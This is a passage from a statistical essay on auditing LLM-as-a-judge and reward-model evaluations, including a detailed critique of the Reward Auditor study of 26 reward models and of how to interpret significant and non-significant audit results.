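Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a related formula to estimate the true share of correct answers:

corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, both rates are the same for every set of answers. One labelled set is then enough for all of them, which makes the method useful when labels are scarce. But this assumption fails for a judge with a systematic weakness, because its verdict also depends on something other than correctness.

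Suppose 60% of short answers and 60% of long answers are correct, but the judge lets more errors through in long ones:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% | |
| Accepted by the judge | 58% | 66% | 8 |
| Corrected with a pooled specificity of 80% | 54% | 66% | 11 |
| Corrected with separate rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

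The pooled correction makes the false difference larger. It applies the same formula to both conditions, so the difference between the corrected shares is the raw difference divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is below 1 for an imperfect judge.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large this error can be with real data. It compares two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting with error rates shared by both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. In this study the judge's error rates differ between the models being evaluated, but the arithmetic is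 the same when they differ between two versions of an answer, such as a short one and a long one.

Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each model, testing whether it differs between them, and treating a difference as a warning sign. But finding no significant difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is accurate. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

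J can also stay the same when a judge has a common kind of weakness. A judge that is merely more lenient with long answers might have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% on short answers, and a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on long ones. J is 0.6 in both cases, but if 60% of the answers in each group are correct, the judge will accept 46% of the short ones and 66% of the long ones. The auditor should compare sensitivity and specificity separately, since a change in either is the kind of weakness the audit is meant to detect.

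### A regression with people and judges together

The UK AI Security Institute hosts *Skewed Score*, which proposes putting human and machine graders into one regression. The model predicts each score or preference from properties of the grader, such as whether it is a person or a language model, and properties of the item, such as its length or which model wrote it. A simple version for the padding audit would be

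score = a + b × judge + c × padded + d × (judge × padded)

where "judge" is 1 for the machine and 0 for a person, and "padded" is 1 for the padded version. Here c is the change in people's scores, and d is how much more the judge's scores change. So d is the change in error from the identity above. With the relabelled pairs from the invented audit, measured as the percentage of verdicts for the worse answer, a is 0, b is 20, c is 3 and d is 3. A large b alone shows that the judge differs from people in general, not that padding affects it.

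For a single condition, this gives the same estimate as subtracting averages. Like the mixed model described earlier, it is more useful when several things vary at once, such as when translated answers also tend to be longer. The models in *Skewed Score* are Bayesian, so they combine the data with prior assumptions and return a range of plausible values for each coefficient. With few labels, those assumptions can considerably affect d.

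The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed in 2025, checks whether a judge could replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators who have labelled the same items. The procedure leaves out each annotator in turn and measures how well that person and the judge each match the others. It then tests whether the judge does at least as well as the person, less a margin that allows for the judge's lower cost. After correcting for the number of tests, the researcher accepts the judge if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

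This test compares the judge with a realistic standard, since people don't always agree with each other either. But it measures overall performance, so an auditor would have to run it separately on cases with and without the condition, with enough labels for both.

### When people disagree

The human majority is not always a reliable reference. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. The rate was 85.7% for vagueness, but only 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, so on those two features people hardly agreed more than they would by chance. Votes for a tie may have lowered the figures slightly.

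Such noisy labels make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of choosing the version that most people would prefer. A majority of three people will choose it about 65% of the time, so even a judge that always chose it would have a miscalibration of about 35%. Much of the 40.6% miscalibration for sycophancy could therefore come from noise in the labels. Comparing skews is safer because individual disagreements partly cancel, but noise still pulls the human figure towards 50%.

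Collecting more votes per item reduces the noise. Arawjo points out that PPI doesn't require annotators to agree, only that the labelled items are a random sample, and suggests averaging several ratings. When people really disagree about an item, the average also represents their opinions more accurately than the majority label does. If six people in ten prefer an answer, a judge that assigns it a 60% chance of being better has made no error.

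A bias that people share with the judge is harder to deal with, because more votes don't remove it. In the relabelled audit, people chose the padded answer three points more often than before. If only one of those points reflects better answers and the other two reflect people being impressed by padding, the judge's true change in error is five points, not three. The measured weakness is always the judge's change in error minus the annotators' own, here five minus two. In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The votes alone don't show whether the lists made those responses better. Questions with checkable answers avoid the problem, and for other material the auditor can use experts who have time to verify the content.

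### Why a second judge is weak confirmation

Checking one judge against another is cheaper than collecting human labels, but it helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each give the wrong verdict on 20% of pairs. When they agree on a pair, the chance that both are wrong is about 6% if their errors are independent and about 16% if their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The second figure is only slightly better than the 20% for one judge alone.

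Larger panels have the same difficulty. The formula used earlier for items that share a prompt applies here. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging six judges reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.5 independent ones would, and adding more judges can never raise the equivalent number above 1.7.

There are good reasons to expect judges to share errors. The four reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues were all trained on the same preference data. The six models that scored the student essays came from different providers, but averaging their scores did not remove the error that varied by topic. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, put the better model 11.5 points behind, close to Mistral Large's 12.7. An auditor without human labels might have taken this agreement for independent confirmation, although both judges had ranked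 the models in the wrong order.

To find out how much a second judge adds, the auditor can subtract the human label from each judge's score on a set of labelled items and correlate the resulting errors. Correlating the raw scores doesn't show this, because two good judges will give similar scores simply by being right. For a specific weakness, the auditor needs the correlation between the judges' changes in error when the condition is added. Estimating it takes human labels with and without the condition, so a second judge can't replace human labels, though it can help the auditor decide which items people should look at first.

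## An audit of 26 reward models, examined step by step

Reward Auditor applies most of the methods described so far to real judges. Zang and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, together with an audit of 26 popular reward models under ten perturbations. They report an effect size for each model under each perturbation, so readers can redo much of the analysis.

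### From reward scores to confidence

Each item in the audit consists of a prompt, a better response and a worse one. A reward model scores both responses, and the gap between the scores determines its confidence in the better one:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of the better response − score of the worse response

This function, called the sigmoid, gives 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for 2 and 99% for 5.

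Measuring confidence can reveal damage that doesn't change accuracy. If typing errors in the prompt shrink the gap from 2 to 1, the model still prefers the better response, but its confidence falls by 0.150, from 0.881 to 0.731.

How a response is scored depends on the type of model. A discriminative model outputs the score directly. For a model trained by direct preference optimisation, the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the trained model assigns to the response and the probability that the original model assigns to it. A generative model reads both responses, writes a short comparison and gives a verdict of A or B. The score for A is the logarithm of the probability of the verdict "A". Generative models also receive instructions to ignore length, formatting and language. Discriminative models can't take such instructions, so the comparison between the types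 is not quite even.

### The test and the decision rule

For each model and perturbation, the auditor does the following:

1. Edit either the prompt or the responses in every item, and calculate the confidence again.
2. Subtract the new confidence from the old one. A positive difference is a loss.
3. Calculate the paired t statistic and paired Cohen's d from these differences.
4. Run a sign-flip test with t as the statistic, counting only random results at least as far in the direction of a loss. This makes the test one-sided.
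5. Correct for the ten perturbations with a group-aware version of Benjamini–Hochberg, adapted from Li and Barber. Edits to the prompt form one group and edits to the responses the other.
6. Declare the model unsuitable for the condition if the p-value is below 0.05 and d is above a margin, m.

In the notation of Zang and colleagues, an edit applies to both the better and the worse response. The invented audit padded only the worse one, to see whether padding could make it win. If both responses become longer, a simple bias toward length raises both scores by a similar amount and leaves the gap between them largely unchanged. The length test in Reward Auditor therefore shows whether a model is worse at telling apart two long responses than two short ones, and a model could pass it but still score padded answers higher.

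The formal alternative hypothesis, stochastic dominance, is also stronger than anything the test can establish. Here it means that, at every confidence level, at least as many pairs fall below that level after the perturbation as before. A significant result supports only the claim that average confidence fell, which can happen when confidence drops sharply on a few pairs even if it rises slightly on most of the others.

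### Results by perturbation and subject

The main audit uses RM-Bench, a benchmark with subsets for chat, code, mathematics and safety. Asterisks in the tables mark the significant losses. On the chat subset, they are distributed as follows:

| Perturbation | Edit | Models with a significant loss (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis formats | Quotation marks around the prompt | 2 |
| Punctuation habits | Extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt | 3 |
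| Irrelevant username | A random username after the prompt | 12 |
| Irrelevant web link | A random link after the prompt | 13 |
| Character noise | Typing errors in the prompt | 11 |
| Length extension | Longer, more detailed responses | 4 |
| Structured presentation | Detailed responses with Markdown formatting | 9 |
| Synonym transformation | Synonyms for key words in the responses | 20 |
| Language conversion | Translated responses | 22 |
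| Structured language conversion | Translated, expanded and formatted responses | 11 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that editing responses is riskier than editing prompts. Edits to responses produced a significant loss in 66 of 130 cases, and edits to prompts in 41 of 130, or 32%. But the whole difference comes from two of the five response edits, synonyms and translation. The other three produced a significant loss in 24 of 78 cases, or 31%.

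Translated responses with extra structure caused significant losses in half as many models as plain translations did. This is odd, because if the models had trouble with foreign languages as such, the two kinds of translation should cause about the same amount of trouble.

The five subsets also differ a great deal:

| RM-Bench subset | Significant losses (of 260) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 107 | 41% |
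| Code | 16 | 6% |
| Mathematics | 28 | 11% |
| Safety, where the better response complies | 113 | 43% |
| Safety, where the better response refuses | 90 | 35% |

In their conference slides, Zang and colleagues summarise this by calling the models robust in objective domains and brittle in subjective ones. Differences in sample size can't explain the contrast, because the tests on code (228 pairs) and mathematics (529) had more power than the tests on chat (129) but found less brittleness.

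Low initial confidence might explain part of it. A model that can't tell a correct proof from a flawed one has a confidence near 50% both before and after the edit, so it will appear robust in the audit. To rule this out, a reader would need each model's average confidence on the unedited items alongside the effect sizes.

The result for mathematics also depends heavily on the benchmark. Zang and colleagues repeated that part of the audit on RewardBench 2, and their table shows 96 significant losses out of 260, or 37%, close to the rate for chat on RM-Bench. They nevertheless write that both benchmarks confirm general robustness in mathematics.

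The results for length extension differ even more between benchmarks. It caused a significant loss in 4 models on RM-Bench chat and in 20 on the chat subset of RewardBench. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the effect went from −0.382, a gain in confidence, to 0.420, a loss. One possible reason is that the better responses in RewardBench were already longer, so expanding both responses would remove an advantage that the model had relied on. Zang and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark may contain data that trigger a particular model's weaknesses more easily. A claim that a model "is vulnerable to length extension" should therefore name the benchmark.

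### Recounting the asterisks

Zang and colleagues write that 80.7% of the models (21 of 26) "fail to maintain suitability across all perturbations" on the chat subset. This could mean that a model fails at least one perturbation or that it fails more widely. By the asterisks in their table, 22 models have at least one significant loss and 4 have none, so 21 is nearly right under the first reading. It is much too high if the phrase means significant losses from both prompt edits and response edits, which 15 models have. The other 7 have significant losses only from response edits.

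Some asterisks look wrong at first. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has an asterisk for an effect of 0.171, but Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 has none for an effect of 0.192. Both results come from the same number of pairs, and at a fixed sample size the larger effect has the smaller p-value.

The correction for multiple tests explains the reversal. Every published change in accuracy on the chat subset is a multiple of 1/129 (0.008, 0.016, 0.023 and so on), which confirms that there are 129 pairs. An effect of 0.192 then has a one-sided p-value of about 0.016 and an effect of 0.171 about 0.027. Suppose the auditor applies ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg to the ten tests for each model:

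| | Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 0.192 | 0.171 |
| p-value | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Rank among the model's ten p-values | 1 | 6 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| Asterisk | No | Yes |

The Llama model's smaller effect passes because five larger effects raise its threshold. None of the Gemma model's p-values passes. The same calculation reproduces the asterisks exactly for 25 of the 26 models, including some where a 0.001 difference in effect size would have changed the result.

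This is surprising, because Zang and colleagues describe a correction that gives each group of perturbations its own weight. All ten effects for the Gemma model are losses, so none of its p-values is above 0.5. Li and Barber's method would therefore estimate that few of the null hypotheses are true, and would make every p-value smaller. Halving them would have given four perturbations an asterisk. The group weights seem to have had no influence on the chat results.

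The Gemma model also illustrates that a row without asterisks is only weak evidence that a model has no systematic weakness. With 129 pairs, this procedure would miss a single real effect of 0.2 among ten perturbations more than 60% of the time.

Qwen3-8B is the exception among the 26 models. It has five asterisks, one of them for an effect of 0.109, which with 129 pairs has a p-value of about 0.11 even before any correction. Ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg correction would give this model no asterisks, leaving 21 models with at least one, which is the number given in the text.

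Other entries need checking too:

- In the table for mathematics on RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B has an asterisk for an effect of 0.011. That would take more than 20,000 items.
- In the same table, an effect of 1.547 has only two asterisks (p < 0.01). An effect that large would earn three (p < 0.001) in any sample of more than about ten items.
- In the safety table for RewardBench 2, Llama3-8B-IDRM has three asterisks for each of three effects between −0.63 and −0.73. These are gains in confidence, and a one-sided test for losses can't find them significant.
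- ArmoRM has the same effect, to three decimal places, for eight of the ten perturbations on the mathematics subsets of two different benchmarks.
- For Qwen3-8B, four of the ten effects are identical on the chat subsets of RM-Bench and RewardBench.

Independent measurements would almost never agree like that, so copying errors are the most likely cause. The broad pattern holds without Qwen3-8B and ArmoRM, as translation still causes a significant loss in 20 of the remaining 24 models and synonyms in 18. Anyone choosing between particular models should first recalculate the effects from the raw scores.

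### A margin in one unit and an effect in another

Zang and colleagues define a model as suitable if the perturbation lowers its average confidence by no more than the margin m. By this definition, m is an amount of confidence, so a margin of 0.10 allows a fall from 0.80 to 0.70. But the decision rule compares m with Cohen's d, which is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

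Suppose a model has a d of 0.15 on 129 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.20 and the margin is 0.10. The average loss of confidence is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, well within the margin, so the model looks suitable under the definition. But under the decision rule, the auditor declares it unsuitable, because the one-sided p-value for a single test is about 0.045 and d is above 0.10.

An auditor could fix this by stating the margin in units of d, but the rule would still check only whether the estimate exceeds the margin, ignoring the estimate's uncertainty. In the example, the 90% confidence interval for d runs from about 0.00 to 0.30. A test against 0.10 instead of zero gives a p-value of about 0.29, so the data provide hardly any evidence that the true effect exceeds the margin.

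With 129 pairs, any loss significant at the 0.05 level has a d of at least 0.146, so requiring d to exceed a smaller margin doesn't change any decision.

An auditor could avoid these problems by applying the margin test described earlier to the average loss of confidence, with the margin in the same unit. The published tables contain only d, so the auditor would have to run the 26 models again to do this.

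### Multiplying every reward by five

A reward model's scores have no natural unit. Multiplying them all by five changes every confidence but no ranking or verdict. The gap that fell from 2 to 1 now falls from 10 to 5. Both values are so high on the sigmoid that confidence drops only from 0.99995 to 0.993, a loss of 0.007 instead of 0.150.

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't solve this, because the change of scale affects some pairs more than others. Suppose that a perturbation shrinks the gap from 2 to 1 in half of the pairs and widens it from 0.2 to 0.5 in the other half:

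| | Original rewards | Rewards multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|
| Change in confidence, first half | −0.150 | −0.007 |
| Change in confidence, second half | +0.073 | +0.193 |
| Average change | −0.039 | +0.093 |
| d (positive for a loss) | 0.35 | −0.93 |

With the original rewards, the audit finds a highly significant weakness. Multiplying the rewards leaves the model's verdicts unchanged, but the model then appears to benefit from the perturbation. All pairs count about equally when the score gaps are small, but when the gaps are large, confidence is close to 0 or 1 for most pairs, so the result depends mainly on the few pairs with nearly equal scores.

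Using the sigmoid is partly defensible for discriminative models, because developers usually train them to make it match people's choices, which pushes the scores towards a scale on which the confidences are meaningful. How well this works varies from model to model, and the argument doesn't carry over directly to the other types. In the usual theory of direct preference optimisation, the reward is a constant, β, times the logarithm of the probability ratio, and β is typically well below 1. The paper's formula omits β. If β were 0.1, the gaps would be ten times as large as they are in the theory.

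Comparisons between models are therefore less reliable than comparisons between perturbations for one model, though the table above shows that even the latter can depend on the scale. An auditor can reduce the problem by fitting one scaling factor per model on separate labelled pairs, so that a model with 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Reporting the change in accuracy next to the change in confidence also helps, because accuracy doesn't depend on the scale.

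### Does the choice of test matter?

Zang and colleagues argue that an audit like theirs needs a permutation test. They tested the differences in confidence for normality, found significant departures for nearly every model under several perturbations, and concluded that a t-test could be unreliable.

But the t-test needs the average difference to be approximately normal, which it usually is with 129 differences that cannot be larger than 1. The choice of test also seems to have made no practical difference, since the recalculation above used the ordinary t distribution and matched the published asterisks, which came from permutation tests, for 25 of 26 models.

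Zang and colleagues nevertheless find that p-values from the t-test and the permutation test diverge a good deal, judged by how well each agrees with the Wilcoxon test. Mixing one-sided and two-sided tests could produce such a gap. Many of the effects in the audit are negative, meaning that confidence rose, and a large rise has a one-sided p-value near 1 but a two-sided p-value near 0. The two kinds of p-value would therefore rank the results very differently. Common statistical software runs the t-test two-sided by default. If this mixing is the cause, the divergence has nothing to do with normality.

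The audit's comparison of test statistics is easier to interpret. Permutation tests based on the mean, the trimmed mean and the t statistic gave p-values whose rank correlations with one another were at least 0.95. The p-values from the median test had a rank correlation of about 0.79 with the others. The median difference measures something different, which is whether confidence fell for a typical pair.

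### Edits that change the content

The audit treats every loss of confidence as a model error, which is correct only if the edit does not change the difference in quality between the two responses. Zang and colleagues publish one example of each perturbation, and several of the examples change the content.

The example of length extension starts from the correct answer that if the first day of a month is a Monday, the twenty-third is a Tuesday. The longer version works through the calculation in more detail but counts one day too many and ends with Wednesday. A reward model *should* give this version a lower score.

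The synonym example begins with a muddled sentence that describes flæskesteg, a Danish dish, as "roast beef" made from pork belly. The version with synonyms calls it roasted pork belly, which removes the mistake. If the original was the worse response in its pair, the edit removed part of the reason to prefer the other response, and a good judge would become less confident in that preference.

The structured translation of a sentence about the longest English word adds that the word rarely comes up in conversation and that it shows the intricacy of the life sciences, neither of which is in the original.

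Three examples can't show how often this happens, but synonym transformation is one of the two perturbations with the most significant losses. Zang and colleagues say that synonym and translation edits alter the semantic core of a response, but elsewhere they attribute the losses to a failure to recognise that the meaning is unchanged. They do not appear to have had people check the edited responses.

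The translations raise another difficulty, because an English-speaking user who receives two answers in Chinese may be unable to use either, in which case the better one loses most of its advantage. Whether a reward model should stay as confident in its preference after translation depends on whether it is judging the content or its usefulness to that user.

This objection applies much less to the edits to the prompt. Someone who asks how to make escargot wants the same answer whether or not a meaningless username follows the question. The 12 models with a significant loss under that edit are probably better evidence of a weakness than the 20 under synonym transformation.

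A broader objection applies to all artificial test items. LMArena, which collects people's votes on pairs of chatbot responses, warns in *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* that preference pairs made by perturbing a model answer introduce bias and don't represent the responses reward models are trained on. The warning was about benchmarks that create the worse response by spoiling a good one, but the rewriting in Reward Auditor could similarly leave traces in both responses. A reward model may react to those traces instead of to the length or the language. Rewriting twice, as Reber and colleagues do, would help to separate the two effects.

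### When a gain in confidence is also a warning

A null hypothesis of no effect and an alternative of lost confidence don't cover every possibility, since a perturbation can also raise confidence. Zang and colleagues defend this choice in an appendix with three arguments. First, they are looking for vulnerabilities, and in practice "no effect" and "improvement" both mean there is no risk to deal with. Second, a permutation test only checks whether the labels "original" and "perturbed" are interchangeable, so the two hypotheses don't have to cover every possibility. Third, their approach follows Ronald Fisher, who used p-values to measure the evidence against a null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who treated testing as a rule for choosing between two decisions, introduced the requirement that the hypotheses be complementary.

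The second argument is sound when applied to the p-value. The third applies better to the p-value than to the paper's decision rule, because that rule is a choice between two decisions, classifying a model as suitable or as unsuitable.

The first argument fails on their own safety data. RM-Bench has two safety subsets. In one, the request is harmless and the better response complies with it. In the other, the request is dangerous and the better response refuses. Here are five effects, where a positive number is a loss of confidence:

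| Reward model | Perturbation | Complying is better | Refusing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Irrelevant username | 0.871 | −0.892 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | Irrelevant web link | 0.578 | −0.734 |
| URM-LLaMa-3-8B | Length extension | 0.670 | −1.416 |
| internlm2-20b-reward | Emphasis formats | −1.003 | 0.536 |
| internlm2-1.8b-reward | Length extension | −0.996 | 0.506 |

In each row, the model loses on one subset and gains on the other. The simplest explanation is that the edit shifts the model's general preference for refusals. With a random username, FsfairX seems to favour refusals whether or not the request is dangerous, which lowers its confidence where it should prefer compliance and raises it where it should prefer refusal. The two internlm2 models shift towards compliance.

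The one-sided test detects a weakness on one subset and none on the other, although a single bias probably produces both numbers. An auditor who had only the subset of dangerous requests would conclude that FsfairX handles usernames and links well. Yet a string of random characters raises its confidence on that subset by almost a full standard deviation, which should worry anyone who plans to train a model on its scores. These five rows are a selection, and not every model shows the pattern as clearly, but a two-sided test would have flagged it wherever it was strong.

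### Predicting the results of training

An audit of a reward model is most useful if it predicts what happens to a language model trained on the scores. Zang and colleagues tested this for chat. They chose five reward models with low risk in their audit and five with high risk. They used each to train two language models, all starting from the same version of Llama 3 8B. They trained one of the two on clean prompts. For the other, they perturbed the prompts and steered the responses towards the styles in the audit, such as longer or more structured text.

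A language model, instructed to consider only logic, accuracy and depth, then compared the two trained models' answers to 100 prompts. For each reward model, this gives the win rate of the model with perturbed training against the one with clean training. If the reward model is robust to perturbations, the win rate should be close to 50%.

The rank correlation between audited risk and win rate was −0.881, so the riskier reward models led to worse results after perturbed training. The traditional measure, the change in a reward model's accuracy under perturbation, had a correlation of only −0.261 with the win rate (p = 0.47). Zang and colleagues conclude that their measure is far more predictive.

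The first correlation is strong evidence of some relationship, since even with only ten models, a rough 95% interval runs from about −0.97 to −0.56. But choosing models from the two ends of the scale makes a correlation look stronger than it is across the whole range, because the models in the middle are the hardest to put in order. If risk and win rate followed a normal distribution, −0.88 among the top and bottom five would correspond to about −0.8 among all 26, which would still be useful for prediction.

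The comparison with accuracy is much less secure. The interval for −0.261 runs from about −0.8 to 0.4, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible. The selection also favours the new measure, because the researchers chose the ten models to differ as much as possible in audited risk rather than in their change of accuracy. They could have made the comparison fair by drawing the models at random or adding some with extreme changes in accuracy.

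The accuracy figures are also puzzling. Zang and colleagues label them as improvements, which would mean that typing errors in the prompt made 23 of the 26 models *more* accurate on the chat subset. The table may instead show losses. With either reading, the figures for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct are hard to reconcile with the main audit. Quotation marks around the prompt changed its accuracy by 51 percentage points, a net change of 66 verdicts out of 129, but hardly changed its confidence (d = 0.047). This could happen if many tiny changes reversed verdicts in one direction and a few large changes in the other direction cancelled them in the average. An error in one of the tables seems at least as likely. Until someone has checked these accuracy figures, their weak correlation with win rates is weak evidence about accuracy as a measure.

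A language model judges the final comparison, and the experiment includes no audit of that model. This matters because perturbed training may well change the length, format or language of the answers. The judge is told to ignore these features and the order of the answers, but that doesn't remove any bias it has. With 100 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about five points. An early version of the paper names GPT-4o as the judge and the later version names GPT-5, yet both report the same correlation for accuracy (−0.261) and the same p-value (0.4671), so it is unclear which model produced the win rates.

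The experiment's conditions also favoured the audit, because the training used the same RM-Bench chat data that had supplied the risk scores and the same kinds of perturbation. A high risk score predicted trouble on prompts and edits similar to those in the audit. To show that the audit predicts problems in real use, researchers would need to train on prompts from actual users, with whatever typing errors, links and languages they contain, and have people compare the results.

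## What a positive or negative result allows one to claim

The p-value of 0.003 in the invented audit is only part of the evidence that the judge favors padded answers. The claim also depends on how the auditor chose the pairs, what the padding changed and how developers run the judge. The p-value does not account for problems with any of these, so the claim can be doubtful even when the result is highly significant.

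### From a small p-value to a claim about the judge

| What has to be true | Evidence for it | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The items represent the stated population | A random sample of the material the judge grades in use | The auditor used pairs that were easy to label |
| The perturbation changes only the condition | Human labels for the edited answers, and harmless control edits | The padding adds a useful fact |
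| The audit tested the judge that developers use | The same version, prompt, answer format and temperature | The provider updates the model after the audit |
| The result recurs on new data | A second audit, planned in advance, with new pairs | The first result was luck |

A result on a few items may reveal little about the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 directories of computer code until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 directories, the same prompt reached only 51.9%. Wahi concludes that the tuning had fitted the prompt to the small subset. That is plausible, but 12 out of 15 has a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 96%, so chance could explain much of the drop. The labels also came from different sources, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out. People labelled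 only the 15 directories, and a model calibrated to human labels labelled the other 39.

A judge's settings can affect the result as much as the choice of items. At a temperature of 0.01, a Qwen model tested by Li and colleagues agreed with people on 61% of MT-Bench items when it compared two answers directly, and on 54% when it graded each answer separately. On harder questions from another benchmark, separate grading did better, agreeing with reference labels from GPT-5.4 on 70% of items, compared with 58% for direct comparison. An audit of one answer format is therefore weak evidence about the other, even for the same model.

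### How often a significant result is true

In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, where 10% of the suspected weaknesses were real and each test had 80% power at the 0.05 level, 64% of the significant results were true. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* uses the same numbers and adds that with 30% power, which is common in neuroscience, the figure falls to 40%.

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a shorter calculation using odds:

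odds after a significant result = odds before × (power / significance level)

If the probability that the weakness is real is 10% before the audit, the odds are 1 to 9. With 80% power and a 5% significance threshold, a significant result multiplies these odds by 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, which gives 16 to 9, or a probability of 64%. If a second, independent audit of the same weakness is also significant, the odds rise by another factor of 16, to about 28 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

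The result depends heavily on the starting probability and the power. The invented audit had only 32% power to detect a loss of three points, so the table includes that figure too:

| Share of suspected weaknesses that are real | One significant audit, 80% power | Two, 80% power | One significant audit, 32% power | Two, 32% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 6% | 29% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 42% | 82% |
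| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 86% | 98% |

Two audits, each with 20% power, together multiply the odds by 4 × 4 = 16, the same as one audit with 80% power. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, likewise warn that a finding can remain improbable even when several weak studies agree.

The formula needs odds, which are easy to confuse with probabilities. *In Search of the Lost Interaction* gives an equivalent formula but describes the starting value as a probability. For a suspicion with an even chance of being true, entering 0.5 instead of odds of 1 lowers the result from 94% to 89%.

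If the first audit is significant and the replication is not, both with 80% power, the probability that the judge has the weakness falls from 64% to 27%. That is still higher than the 10% before either audit, so a single failed replication doesn't prove that the first result was a false alarm.

### What the 97% assumes

Nobody has counted what share of suspected judge weaknesses are real, so the 10% starting probability is an assumption. It will be too low for a weakness that auditors have already found in several similar judges, and probably too high for one of hundreds of features that a search program proposed. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made it widely known in medicine that the chance a positive finding is true depends on this starting probability.

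The calculation also assumes that people hear about every attempt. Suppose ten teams independently test the same suspicion with 80% power, and the public learns only that at least one of them got a significant result. By the formula of Moonesinghe and colleagues, the probability that the weakness is real is then 22%, because ten tests of a sound judge produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. If at least three of the ten results are significant, the probability is 91%. If people knew that exactly one was significant, they could be almost certain that the weakness was not real, because ten tests with 80% power would practically never miss a real weakness nine times.

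The assumption most likely to fail in an audit is that the two results can be wrong only by chance, and independently. Suppose that for 90 of the 900 unreal weaknesses, the edit accidentally changes something else that affects the verdicts, such as the correctness of the answer. An audit will detect these accidental effects as readily as real weaknesses:

| | Real weaknesses | Flawed edits | Chance alone | Share that are real |
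|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant in the first audit | 80 | 72 | 40.5 | 42% |
| Significant again with new pairs and the same kind of edit | 64 | 57.6 | 2 | 52% |

The replication removes nearly all the false alarms due to chance but keeps most of those due to flawed edits, so the probability reaches only 52% instead of 97%. If the second auditor designs a new edit whose flaws are unrelated to those of the first edit, the probability reaches about 82%. A second audit of a claim about padding should therefore use new questions and a different way of writing the padding.

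### Reporting a posterior for the effect

The 64% is an average over all significant results, including those just below 0.05. The formula gives the same figure for p = 0.003 as for p = 0.049, although the first is stronger evidence. It also classifies a weakness only as real or not real, although the developer mainly needs to know how large the loss is.

A Bayesian analysis avoids both problems. The auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the loss of accuracy before seeing the data. Combining it with the data gives a posterior, the distribution afterwards. For the invented audit, suppose the prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, so that the auditor expects neither a loss nor a gain. Its standard deviation represents how large such effects typically are:

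| Standard deviation of the prior (points) | Average loss in the posterior, with 95% interval (points) | Probability of any loss | Probability of a loss above three points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 (−0.2 to 4.5) | 97% | 25% |
| 3 | 4.2 (0.9 to 7.4) | 99% | 76% |
| 10 | 5.8 (2.0 to 9.6) | 99.9% | 92% |

Under all three priors, padding very probably reduces the judge's accuracy. The conclusion about the three-point margin depends on the prior, so 400 pairs are too few to settle that question without outside knowledge. Larger audits of similar judges could justify one prior over the others. Without such audits, the auditor can publish the results for several priors and let readers choose.

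The posterior also pulls the six-point estimate towards zero, which counteracts the exaggeration in significant results from small samples. But it relies on the same pairs and padding as the p-value, so it doesn't protect against a flawed edit or an unrepresentative sample.

### What a negative result rules out

The odds calculation also works for non-significant results. If a suspected weakness has a 10% chance of being real, a non-significant result from an audit with 80% power lowers that chance to about 2%. With 32% power, the chance falls only to about 7%, so the auditor has learned little. Only an equivalence or non-inferiority test, with a margin fixed in advance, can support the claim that any loss is tolerable.

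For rare but serious failures, an auditor may simply count them. Suppose a classifier that screens for dangerous requests handles 300 randomly chosen ones without missing any. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

so the data still allow a rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. A convenient approximation for the upper limit is 3 / n, where n is the number of trials without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. At a failure rate of 1%, a classifier that receives 100,000 dangerous requests would let about 1,000 through.

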